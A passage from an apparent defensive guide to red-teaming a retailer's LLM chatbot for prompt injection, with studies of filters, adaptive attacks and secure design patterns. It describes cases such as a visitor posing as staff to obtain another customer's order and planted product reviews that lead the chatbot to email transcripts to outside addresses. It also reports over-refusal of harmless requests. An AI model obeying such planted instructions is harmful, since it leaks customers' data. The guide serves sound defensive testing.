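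Scanners can multiply these attacks by rewording or encoding them. OWASP AI Exchange treats this as a test of the filters and gives it little weight in estimating risk. If an attack works in its plain form but ten altered versions fail, the failures mainly show that the attacker needs to make some effort, and tools that do this work are easy to get. Altered versions are more informative when the plain attack fails, because one of them may get through. The developer should report them separately from the originals, since fifty weak variations of one attack can pull down the overall success rate.

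### Scanning the whole application

The scanner should send its attacks through the application's own endpoint, so that the application handles them with the same system prompt, filters and tools as a visitor's message. IMDA calls this output testing and places it before tests of individual components, which help to find out why the application as a whole gave a poor result.

A scan of the bare model is one such component test, useful mainly for comparison. If an attack to extract a marker from the instructions works on the bare model with a minimal system prompt but fails on the complete chatbot, something in the application has stopped it. The tester may be able to tell from the logs whether it was the filter or the longer system prompt. Attacks on tools are harder to compare, because a bare model has no tools unless the tester supplies their descriptions. A good result from the bare model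 doesn't replace a scan of the application, which may join texts or call functions in ways that the model's maker never tested.

Before the attacks begin, the developer should confirm that the ordinary functions work, including that the first test customer can look up their own order and receive their own transcript. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends checking security controls before the attacks, because a control that was already broken looks the same in the results as one that failed under attack.

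Each attempt should start in a fresh session, because an earlier attack in the same conversation can make the chatbot more likely to refuse or comply with the next one. Some chatbots keep information about a customer between conversations, so the tester has to reset the test account too. The turns of a multi-turn attack stay in one session, and OWASP AI Exchange recommends running these attacks separately from single-message ones.

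The scan runs each attack five times because the chatbot's replies vary. Five runs are a compromise between cost and coverage. They will nearly always catch an attack that works half the time, but more often than not they will miss one that works one time in ten.

### Planting text in documents and records

OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing indirect injection by sending the planted text through the same route as real documents, and checking that the search retrieves it before looking at what the model does with it. A planted review can fail because the search ranked it too low, which isn't evidence that the model resisted it.

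For the retailer, one attempt might go as follows:

1. One test customer posts a review of the kettle that contains an instruction for the chatbot.
2. The application refreshes its knowledge base in the usual way.
3. A different test customer opens a fresh chat and asks an ordinary question about the kettle.
4. The scanner checks in the log that the review was among the retrieved passages.
5. The evaluator checks the tool calls and the reply against the success condition.
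6. The tester deletes the review and refreshes the knowledge base before planting the next one.

The review can stay in place for all five repeats of the same attack, as long as each starts in a fresh chat. If it is still there during the next attack, the chatbot may read two sets of instructions at once, and the tester won't know which one it followed. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends checking that a deleted document disappears from the search index and any cache, which holds copies for faster access. This check tests the application too, because an attack continues if the chatbot keeps reading a stored copy of a malicious review after the retailer removes it from the website.

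The position and wording of the review affect whether the search finds it. Applications usually split documents into passages before indexing them, so if the review is long, its instruction may be split between two passages. OWASP AI Exchange advises testing documents that are only loosely relevant to the question too, because search systems sometimes retrieve unexpected passages. The tester should also vary the questions, because real customers will not phrase them as the tester would.

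### Running harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses every message would pass any injection scan, so the developer needs to run ordinary requests alongside the attacks and define what counts as a correct answer to each. OWASP AI Exchange calls this positive testing and also applies it to the filters, which may block harmless messages. IMDA also has developers check whether an application has become too cautious to be helpful.

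The most informative legitimate requests resemble attacks. A customer might ask whether they can ignore the instructions in their kettle's leaflet to descale it every month, and a filter that looks for phrases about ignoring instructions could block the question. A customer might also ask for their own address, ask for a transcript to be sent to the address on their account, or ask what the reviews complain about. All of these requests use the same data and functions as the attacks, so a fix that blocks the attacks can easily break them.

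The developer should also run each harmless request several times and report the share wrongly refused next to the attack success rate. Anyone comparing two versions of the chatbot can then see whether the safer one refuses more of its customers' harmless requests.

### A worked scan

The retailer's results might look like this, using invented figures. The scan uses 60 attack prompts, with 36 entered in the chat box and 24 placed in product reviews. The scanner runs each prompt five times in fresh sessions, for a total of 300 attempts. According to the logs, the search retrieved the planted review in every attempt that needed one. The evaluator flags nine of the 300 attempts.

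| Attack prompt (invented) | Attempts | Flagged | Confirmed by hand | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor poses as technical staff in the chat | 5 | 4 | 4 | The lookup returned the second test customer's order |
| Kettle review asks for a transcript to go to an outside address | 5 | 2 | 2 | The email function sent the transcript to the test mailbox |
| Toaster review asks for a certain phrase | 5 | 3 | 0 | The chatbot quoted the phrase while warning the customer about the review |
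| The other 57 prompts | 285 | 0 | 0 | No success condition met |
| Total | 300 | 9 | 6 | |

The scanner's headline figure is therefore 3%, or 2% after hand review. For the person who has to fix the chatbot, it is much more useful to know that two of the 60 prompts worked, one of them in four tries out of five.

The scanner also sent 40 harmless requests, five times each. The chatbot wrongly refused five of these 200 attempts, all on the question about ignoring the leaflet.

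### Reading and replaying the flagged replies

Sorting the flagged attempts by prompt saves time, because the nine flags here cover only three cases. NVIDIA's garak includes a small analysis script that lists the probes and prompts with the most hits.

The developer then reads each flagged attempt in full, including the tool calls. For the toaster review, the reply is enough to show that the chatbot did nothing wrong. The evaluator flagged it because it searched for a phrase that also appeared in the attack, a fault that the dummy target would have revealed. For the other two prompts, the reply alone could be misleading. For example, the chatbot may tell the supposed technician that it cannot share customer details after the lookup has already returned them. The confirmed count is a minimum, because there may be successful attacks among the 291 attempts that the evaluator passed, which this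 review does not cover.

Next, the developer replays the two working attacks by hand, in new sessions. Suppose the staff impersonation works in eight tries out of ten and the kettle review in three. These successes show that the original results did not depend on an accident of the scanner, such as a session left open. The developer can also simplify each attack to see which part matters. Even if the kettle review had failed in all ten replays, its two original successes would still stand, since the log records that the transcript reached the outside mailbox. OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report how often a finding recurs, but also warns against dismissing an outcome with a serious impact because it is rare.

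Severity depends on who can carry out the attack and what they gain. The OWASP AI Exchange advises assuming that attackers already know the attacks in the test set. Anyone can type into the chat, so someone is likely to try impersonating staff sooner or later, and they need only a valid order number. If the retailer numbers its orders in sequence, a valid one is easy to guess. The kettle review is harder to exploit, because the attacker has to get it past moderation and then wait for a customer to ask about the kettle, but once published it can reach many customers without further effort.

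OWASP AI Exchange allows a test to pass despite a successful attack if the system raises an alert and the response comes soon enough to limit the harm. This exception could apply to a false answer that staff can correct within the hour. It would be hard to justify for the transcript email, which is sent within seconds and can't be recalled.

### Tracing the cause and fixing it

The staff impersonation worked partly because the model treated the visitor as technical staff, and partly because the lookup function accepted an order number that did not belong to the customer in the chat. The quickest response would be to add a line to the system prompt saying that technical staff never use the customer chat. A replay of the attack might then fail, and the developer might consider the matter closed, even though the lookup function would still accept other customers' order numbers.

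The developer can confirm this by calling the lookup function directly, without the model, using the first customer's session and the second customer's order number. The function returns the record. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing every tool this way, because an injection can override a rule that exists only in the system prompt. The developer then changes the function to check that the order belongs to the person in the chat. For the kettle review, the developer similarly changes the email function to ignore any address the model supplies and use the one on the customer's account.

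For the toaster review, the developer fixes the test by changing the attack to ask for a word that it describes but doesn't state. The developer then runs the new test five times against the old version of the chatbot. The attack fails each time, so the fix has not hidden a real success.

The developer then runs the harmless requests first, since they take less time than the full scan. In the invented record, wrongful refusals have risen from 5 to 15 out of 200. All ten new refusals come from two requests by guests who ordered without an account, so the lookup function has no customer to compare with the order. The developer changes the website so that it asks guests for the email address on their order before the chat opens, sends a confirmation code to that address, and passes the verified address to the function separately from the conversation. Wrongful refusals fall back to 5. The question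 about the leaflet still triggers the filter, but the developer leaves that for a separate change because altering the filter now would mean running another round of attacks.

### Rerunning the scan and keeping the cases

The developer then reruns all 60 prompts against the final version, five times each, because the changes may have introduced new weaknesses that the two prompts that worked earlier would miss. The evaluator reports 0 successes in 300 attempts, meaning that none of these prompts met its success condition in five tries.

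According to the logs, the model still requested the second customer's order or tried to send a transcript to the outside address in five of the 300 attempts. The success rate doesn't count them because the functions blocked the calls. The model is about as easy to fool as before, and the fix works because it no longer depends on the model. If the developer had counted these attempts as successful attacks, the chatbot would have scored 5 out of 300. The scan report should therefore give the success conditions along with the rate, and the developer should not change them between two scans without rescoring the earlier one.

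The developer adds both working attacks to the regression tests, which are rerun whenever the application changes. Each case needs the attack, the test accounts, any planted review, the success condition and the number of repeats. Wilson (2025), in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, a paper for the security training organisation SANS, argues that automated tests during development can show how well an application's guidelines for the model withstand prompt injection. Such tests suit the retailer's two cases well.

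A program can also test the repaired functions directly, by calling the lookup with one customer's session and another customer's order number and checking that it refuses. This test involves no model, costs almost nothing and should give the same answer every time, so it can run on every change to the code. The replayed attacks remain useful because a later developer might add a second lookup tool and forget the ownership check. The direct test would still pass, since it calls only the old function, but the staff impersonation might succeed through the new one.

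## How well do instructions, model training and filters stop injections?

The repaired functions stopped the attacks on the retailer's chatbot, but the model still followed the attacker in five of the 300 attempts. The developer can try to make the model harder to fool by adding instructions to the prompt or choosing a model trained to rank instructions by source. They can also run a filter that looks for injections, to keep the attacker's text from reaching the model. These measures can block many well-known attacks, but they do much worse against an attacker who keeps revising the attack. Some filters also stop the chatbot from doing its ordinary work.

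### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest defence is a warning in the system prompt. The retailer's developer could write that product reviews may contain instructions and that the model must not follow them. This adds a few dozen tokens to each model call, but the model may still ignore the warning.

Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. If a customer asks whether the kettle switches itself off, the application sends the question, then the retrieved reviews, then the question again, so the model reads the question last. The repetition uses extra tokens, and a chatbot with tools may have to repeat the request after every tool result.

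Spotlighting marks the untrusted text. The application might put special delimiters around each review, and the system prompt tells the model to treat everything inside them as information and never as instructions.

Sandwiching and spotlighting of this kind address only indirect injection. When the user is the attacker, their request is the attack, so sandwiching would send it to the model twice.

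Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested warnings, delimiters and sandwiching on an agent built on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. With no defence, planted instructions succeeded in 56% of 100 test cases. Warnings and delimiters gave weak protection. Sandwiching did better, partly because it made the model produce more garbled output, which counts as a failed attack but is also useless to a customer. It was still the best of the three when the researchers counted only valid output.

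### Models trained to rank instructions

Model makers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the retailer's rules outrank the visitor's message. Unlike sandwiching, this training can therefore help against direct injection too. A developer who uses a model through a provider cannot change the training, only choose between models.

A developer who runs an open-weight model can train it further. StruQ, short for structured queries, puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the prompt, then trains the model on examples with instructions planted in the data so that it learns to follow only the instruction part. SecAlign uses pairs of replies to such prompts to train the model to prefer the reply that does the original task over the one that obeys the planted instruction. Meta SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained in a similar way. The model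 still has to learn to separate instructions from data, unlike a database handling a parameterised query.

Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on examples in which it had resisted a planted instruction, and the success rate of their original attacks fell from 56% to 12%. Fine-tuning takes computing time and training examples, and the developer has to repeat it when changing models.

### Filters and their mistakes

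An input filter checks text before the model reads it. The retailer could run one on the customer's messages and on every retrieved review. An output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it, and could block a link to an unknown site. It must also check the tool calls to catch a stolen transcript, as a scanner's evaluator must.

Many filters are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. They estimate the probability that a text is an attack, and the application blocks anything above a threshold. Other filters use a general-purpose language model to classify the text or to remove only the suspicious passage. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, the filter caught 65% of attacks containing computer-generated gibberish but none of those written in ordinary sentences.

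Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how often three released classifiers err: one from the company Protect AI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. He set each classifier's threshold to flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in a public collection, then used the same threshold on other kinds of text.

| | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
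| Direct injections missed | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Documents with planted scams or misinformation missed | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Documents with planted instructions that change the output, such as translating it, missed | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words flagged | 46% | 19% | 13% |

The filters detected most jailbreaks, which resemble the attacks their makers trained them on, but did much worse on instructions hidden in documents. Unfamiliarity with the attacks cannot fully explain the results, because Biswas took the direct injections from the same collection used to set the thresholds.

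His main finding is that the filters are confident when they are wrong. On average, they gave the attacks they missed at least a 99% probability of being harmless. This is largely because the thresholds were all below 3%, so any missed attack must have had a very low score. The scores for all attacks, caught or missed, are stronger evidence. Planted instructions that change the output got an average attack probability of about 15% from Protect AI's filter and under 1% from both versions of Prompt Guard. A developer who planned to send borderline cases to a human reviewer would therefore miss many attacks, because their scores would be too low to count as borderline. Raising the thresholds would reduce false alarms but could only increase misses.

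The filters seem to react more to alarming content than to the presence of an instruction. Protect AI's filter gave harmlessly worded instructions an average attack probability of 52% when they stood alone and 7% inside a document. To check whether the extra length caused the drop, Biswas surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of filler. The average was 60% with meaningless filler and 0.7% with coherent text. An attacker who hides an instruction in the retailer's reviews might lower its score in the same way by adding a few ordinary remarks about the kettle.

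Many of the attacks that the filters missed were successful. Biswas ran the planted instructions on two small open-weight models with no other defence, and about two in five succeeded. Protect AI's filter and the larger Prompt Guard had let through 53–68% of the successful attacks, and the smaller Prompt Guard had let through nearly all of them. Many of the successful attacks only made the model answer in emoji or another language, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks that misuse tools.

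Biswas also tried a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a filter. It missed fewer direct injections (31%) and flagged only 3% of the harmless prompts that contained suspicious words, but it missed 80% of the planted instructions that change the output. An injection can also work on the filter itself. When he added a sentence to the attacks saying that the text was safe, Qwen's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The same sentence made Protect AI's filter and the larger Prompt Guard catch far more of the attacks.

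False alarms matter even at low rates because most visitors are honest. Suppose the retailer's chatbot receives 2,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks. A filter that catches half the attacks and flags 1% of the other messages would stop five attacks and block about 20 legitimate messages.

### Twelve defences against four kinds of attacker

Designers of defences have often tested them on fixed collections of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. Ten of the defences address prompt injection and two address jailbreaks. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

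All four kinds of attacker propose an attack, see how well it does, keep the most promising versions and revise them. They differ in who or what does the revising:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to change. Nasr and colleagues found this method unreliable and used it on only one defence.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress.
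- A search attack has a language model rewrite the best attacks so far, with up to 800 queries to the target for each scenario.
- Human attackers entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and they could watch the target's reasoning and tool calls as it responded.

Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. (This version of spotlighting marked the trusted text instead of the untrusted text.) Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with the search attack. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against StruQ, although the goal there was only to make the model print a chosen phrase. It also succeeded 98% of the time against an optimised system prompt meant to prevent jailbreaks,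 and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training method with the same purpose.

The search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three filters placed in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro (Protect AI's filter, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor). It succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, another small classifier.

The last two defences depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the key. The attackers got past this check in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes any of the same tool calls, the instruction to make them probably came from the untrusted text. MELON needs extra model calls. The search attack still beat it 76% of the time when the attackers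 didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when they did.

The search attack counts as successful in a scenario if any one of its 800 queries works, so a 96% success rate does not mean that 96 out of 100 attack messages get through. The static test tries only one fixed attack, so some of the increase comes from having more tries. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how many tries the search needed. They come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to do simulated office and travel tasks.

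| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
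| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

On this model, spotlighting and sandwiching had almost no effect on the agent's ordinary tasks or on the attacker, who needed a median of 14 queries to succeed instead of 13. PIGuard more than tripled the median, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

The contrast between 1% and 95% does not hold for every model in the table. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the static attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. The 1% result came from using Spotlighting with Meta SecAlign, which resisted 95% of the static attacks on its own. GPT-5 Mini resisted all the static attacks with no added defence, so a developer who tested a filter on it with only those attacks might credit the filter for the model's resistance. The search attack still succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios with no added defence, and in 47% to 81%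 with one, depending on the defence.

The effect on ordinary tasks also varies between models. The original Llama 3.3 70B completed 57% of them without spotlighting and 39% with it. Meta SecAlign completed 73% with no added defence, so its extra training does not seem to have made it less useful, at least on this benchmark.

### Human attackers and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared the human participants with the search attack on 29 scenarios both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people may have tried a scenario that the search attempted only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

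Most of the participants' submissions failed, and fewer than 1% worked when GPT-5 Mini ran with spotlighting. A defence like this would stop almost every casual attempt on the retailer's chatbot but would still fail if enough people kept trying.

### How far these results apply

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence is not secure if a day of computing on ordinary hardware can break it. Their search attack also received feedback that an outsider would rarely get, including each filter's confidence score. A visitor who types into the retailer's chat can at least see the replies and try again, but someone who plants a review may never learn what the chatbot did.

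The researchers also tested most of the defences one at a time, while a real chatbot may use several. When they paired Meta SecAlign with each of the four filters, the search attack still succeeded in 64–95% of scenarios. The lowest rate was with PIGuard. That pairing did slightly better than PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was far from secure.

The headline rates also can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original tests where they could. The tasks, models and definitions of success therefore differ. Making StruQ's model print a phrase, for example, is not the same as making an agent leak someone's data.

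Nasr and colleagues regard filters as a useful but limited part of a broader defence, because they are easy to deploy and can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". This seems right for a public chatbot, which will probably receive many copied attacks and few that someone has spent days refining. But a filter helps only if the chatbot stays usable, and the results in the table make that doubtful for PIGuard and Protect AI's filter.

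Zhan and colleagues reached a similar result earlier in 2025 with an even better-informed attacker, who had complete access to the model, the defence and the prompts and used it to compute a string of text to add to each attack. All eight defences they tested, including the fine-tuned Vicuna, then failed more than half the time. The share of attacks that Protect AI's classifier caught fell from 61% to 1% on one agent and to 10% on the other. The study covered only two small models, tested the defences separately and did not measure their effect on ordinary use. The method needs the model's internal values, so an attacker could not compute strings this way for a proprietary model.

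### Attackers with fewer resources

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against an attacker closer to one the retailer might face. This attacker learns only whether an injection worked and gets six rounds of revision. It must also find one injection that works across several users' requests, much as a planted review has to work whatever the customer asks. The reported rate is the share of cases in which that injection succeeds, so hundreds of tries don't raise it as they do the search attack's rate.

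On an agent using GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with the static attack to 28%. It rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove injections, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's filter. Two of the researchers helped develop PIGuard, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failures. The increase was much smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the rate against PIGuard reached 4.6%. A filter and a more resistant model can therefore still block most attacks from a modest attacker.

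PIGuard and Protect AI's filter also cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half with every model, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed.

Ma and colleagues found that an attack's success also depends on what the user asks for. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 54% of the time when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second case, the attacker's text can look like one of the document's ordinary instructions. Customers' questions about kettles are closer to the first case. If the retailer let customers upload a letter and ask the chatbot to "sort this out", the same filter might protect them much less.

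### Newer models and defences

Model training has improved since Nasr and colleagues ran their tests. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested seven recent models in November 2026. They switched off the filters around their own company's models to measure the models alone. A group of attacking AI agents could make up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios, and a model counted as resisting a scenario only if every try failed.

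| Model | Scenarios resisted after 150 tries | Scenarios resisted after all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon's lead over the other models is far larger than any improvement from spotlighting or sandwiching in the earlier study, so the choice of model may matter more than the wording of the prompt. The attacker still eventually succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in a third of the scenarios. The attacker's strength matters too, since Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 tries in every scenario when any of three weaker Gemini models ran the attack.

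In this test, the attacker tried to make the model take harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a health reading during a conversation about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose these actions to measure whether a model follows planted instructions, separately from whether it recognises harmful ones. A model might refuse to send a customer's address to a stranger more often than these figures suggest. But many actions an attacker would want from the retailer's chatbot, such as looking up an order, are also harmless in themselves.

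Kurakin and colleagues also write that human testing is close to its limit as a way of finding weaknesses, at least in Gemini models. Their evidence is that attacks collected in a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Those are old attacks replayed against new models. The result shows that the models have improved, but it doesn't show what hundreds of people could find by attacking Gemini 4 Argon directly, as the participants did with the 2025 models.

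Designers of new defences now often test them with an adaptive attack. *MINE* (November 2026) describes a filter that checks how relevant each passage of a document is to the question and removes the suspicious ones, taking less than a second per question on average. Its designers tested it with an attack that exploited full knowledge of the method, which succeeded in 4.8% of cases on one set of questions and 23.2% on another. These results are promising, but the designers also created the attack, and it follows a single plan. An outside team that kept revising its attacks might do considerably better.

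*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, across several defences on a small model, the average of the highest success rates rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of that increase could come from the choice of test cases, because the static figure covers 420 cases while the adaptive one covers 40 that were chosen because they were vulnerable.

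### Choosing defences for the retailer's chatbot

The developer should probably start by comparing models, since a more resistant one protects against both kinds of injection and doesn't necessarily refuse more customers. The comparison should use the retailer's own system prompt and tools, because benchmarks and model makers' published injection rates don't cover them. Spotlighting and sandwiching are easy enough to try next, but the developer still has to rerun the harmless requests, given the fall in Llama's performance.

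A filter needs a longer trial. The developer could run it on the staging copy without blocking anything, and record which attacks and harmless requests it would have stopped. The shares it stops may differ from the published rates, because a shop's messages and reviews do not look like the text in a public collection. If the filter catches few attacks that the model would have followed, or flags too many ordinary questions, the developer can leave it out.

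None of these defences justifies removing the ownership check from the order-lookup function. The check blocks access to other customers' orders however the attacker words the request.

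## How can the design of the application limit the damage?

The model plays no part in the ownership check, and a developer can design the rest of the application the same way. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. The developer assumes, as David C advises, that some injection will succeed, and works out what the application would then allow.

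### Permissions and authorisation

Least privilege means giving each component only the access it needs. Most customers only want to know where their parcel is, so the retailer's lookup function can return just the items, the status and the delivery date instead of the whole order record. An injection then cannot disclose a home address through the function, because the address never enters the assembled text. However, the chatbot can no longer tell customers which address they gave and has to send them to their account page.

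The same principle applies to what the chatbot reads. In one case study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that the knowledge base of a furniture shop's support chatbot contains no product reviews. Only staff can then write to the knowledge base, so planted text is much less likely. The retailer could remove its reviews too, but its chatbot could then no longer say what customers complain about.

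Authorisation decides whether a particular person may do a particular thing. The chatbot's database account can read every order, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised. It tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting. The retailer's application has to get that information from the website's login session, which the server keeps outside the conversation. If the model supplies the customer number, an attacker can get it to supply someone else's. A safer function doesn't accept a customer number from the model, and the application fills it in from the session.

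This guarantees that the model can reach only the logged-in customer's orders through that function, whatever text it has processed. It does not help if someone has stolen the customer's password. Logged-in customers don't have to do anything extra, and guests only have to confirm their email address.

The developer can treat other arguments the same way, removing those that code can supply and validating the rest. Suppose the retailer lets the chatbot file returns. The model proposes an item, and the code checks that the customer bought it and that the return period is still open, then looks up how much the customer paid. An injection could still start an unwanted return, but it could not inflate the refund.

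Free text is harder to validate. The repaired email function no longer sends transcripts to an attacker, but a planted review could still put a phishing link into the chat, and the function would then email that link to the customer from the retailer's own address. The function could instead email a link to the transcript on the retailer's website, where the application controls how the text appears. The customer would then have to log in to read it.

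### Confirmation by a person

Some permitted actions, such as cancelling an order, are harmful if the customer did not want them, so the application can ask the customer to confirm them first. Ordinary code should write the confirmation message from the actual tool call and accept the answer only through a button on the page. If the model writes the message, an injection can make it describe a cancellation as a status check, and if the model interprets a typed "yes", it can report a "yes" that the customer never gave.

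Confirmation cannot replace authorisation, because it guarantees only that somebody pressed the button. It can protect an honest customer from a planted review, but a visitor who is attacking the chatbot will confirm the action they want it to take.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that people asked to confirm actions approve unsafe ones when they are tired or overloaded, and may stop reading the requests if they find them annoying. Careful readers can also miss things, such as data that an attacker has encoded in characters the screen doesn't display. The retailer should probably ask for confirmation of cancellations and returns, which are rare and inconvenient to undo, but never of ordinary lookups.

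### Links, images and markup

A reply can do harm without any tool call. An image tag can leak data through the picture's address, and a link can do the same if the customer clicks on it. In the furniture shop's case, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a customer whom an attacker has tricked into pasting a malicious prompt, so a shop faces the risk of such leaks even if it keeps reviews out of its knowledge base.

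The safest option is to display replies as plain text and escape any markup, so that the browser shows the markup as characters instead of loading images or running scripts from the reply. If the retailer wants product pictures and links, the model can output a product number and the code can look up the picture and page, so that the model never writes a web address that the browser will use.

A content security policy adds a second barrier. The website sends the browser a list of permitted sources for images, scripts and other material. The policy does not normally stop a customer from following a link, so the application still has to deal with links itself. Building links from product numbers is safer than allowing only links to the retailer's own domain, because many websites have a page that forwards visitors to another address.

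These measures stop the automatic leaks, but the chatbot can still show customers text written by an attacker. A customer could copy a phishing address that appears as plain text, or call an attacker's phone number. The chatbot also can no longer link to a manufacturer's manual unless the developer adds the manual to the product record.

### Keeping data, untrusted text and outgoing channels apart

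Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a rule for combining permissions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers changes that involve no data theft, such as cancelling an order.

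The retailer's chatbot has all three properties. The developer could divide its work between a product session, which reads reviews but has no tools, and an order session, which has both tools but never retrieves reviews. David C cites a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This leads to the same division, because a reviewer may not look up orders, so the chatbot should not be able to do so while it is reading reviews.

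A customer who asks about a kettle and then about a parcel would move from one session to the other. The order session has to start with an empty conversation, because an earlier answer may repeat an instruction from a planted review. The customer may therefore have to explain the problem again.

Visitors' own messages are untrustworthy too, so the order session still has all three properties until code restricts one of them. For email, the code does this by fixing the recipient. Meta accepts a similar restriction for its example email assistant, which may send messages freely only to trusted recipients. With both the fixed recipient and the ownership check, a visitor who attacks the order session can obtain only their own data.

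Meta also allows an agent to change properties partway through a session if the change blocks the attacker's route. For example, the retailer's product session could gain access to the customer's order if the application first switched off email and outside links for the rest of the chat. The customer could continue the same conversation, but the chatbot could no longer email them the transcript.

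The rule aims to prevent only the most serious consequences. Meta says it does not cover misinformation in a reply. The rule's terms are also open to interpretation. A chatbot that reads reviews and sends email, but cannot see orders, complies if the developer decides that the mail server is not a sensitive system. An attacker could still use an injection to make the chatbot send phishing mail.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

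Separate sessions don't work when one request needs everything. Suppose a logged-in customer asks the chatbot to find out which kettle they ordered, check whether its reviews mention leaks and email them the answer. In the usual design, the model reads the reviews and then chooses its next tool call, so a planted review can influence the choice. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model has to commit to a list of steps beforehand:

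1. Look up the customer's latest order.
2. Retrieve the reviews of that product.
3. Write an answer.
4. Email the answer to the customer.

The application then runs these steps and no others, so text in the reviews cannot add a tool call or change the order of the calls. It can still change the inputs to those calls, which here means the answer and therefore the email. The pattern also does not protect against direct injection, because the model then makes its plan from the attacker's message.

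In the stricter action-selector pattern, the model only picks an action from a fixed list and never reads the result. When a customer asks about a parcel, for example, the application displays a link to their order page. Planted text cannot affect the model if the model never reads it, but the chatbot can no longer compare or summarise anything. The pattern could still suit a shop where most questions are about parcels and passwords.

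Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper led by researchers at NVIDIA, that a fixed plan also has drawbacks. An ordinary error can break it, and some tasks only become clear along the way. If the kettle went out in two parcels, for example, the chatbot might need a second lookup that the plan doesn't include. They argue that agents in changing environments need to revise their plans and permissions, but that untrusted text can then influence both again. They suggest, but have not tested, having a model judge each proposed change from a short, structured description, without reading the untrusted text itself.

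They also point out that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require such a revision. Since many evaluations of these designs use AgentDojo, published results probably understate how much a fixed plan would limit a chatbot in practice.

### A separate model for untrusted text

In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. For the kettle question, the privileged model would prompt the quarantined one to find what reviewers wrote about leaks. An answer returned as ordinary text could contain a planted instruction, so the application has to restrict the answer or hide it from the privileged model.

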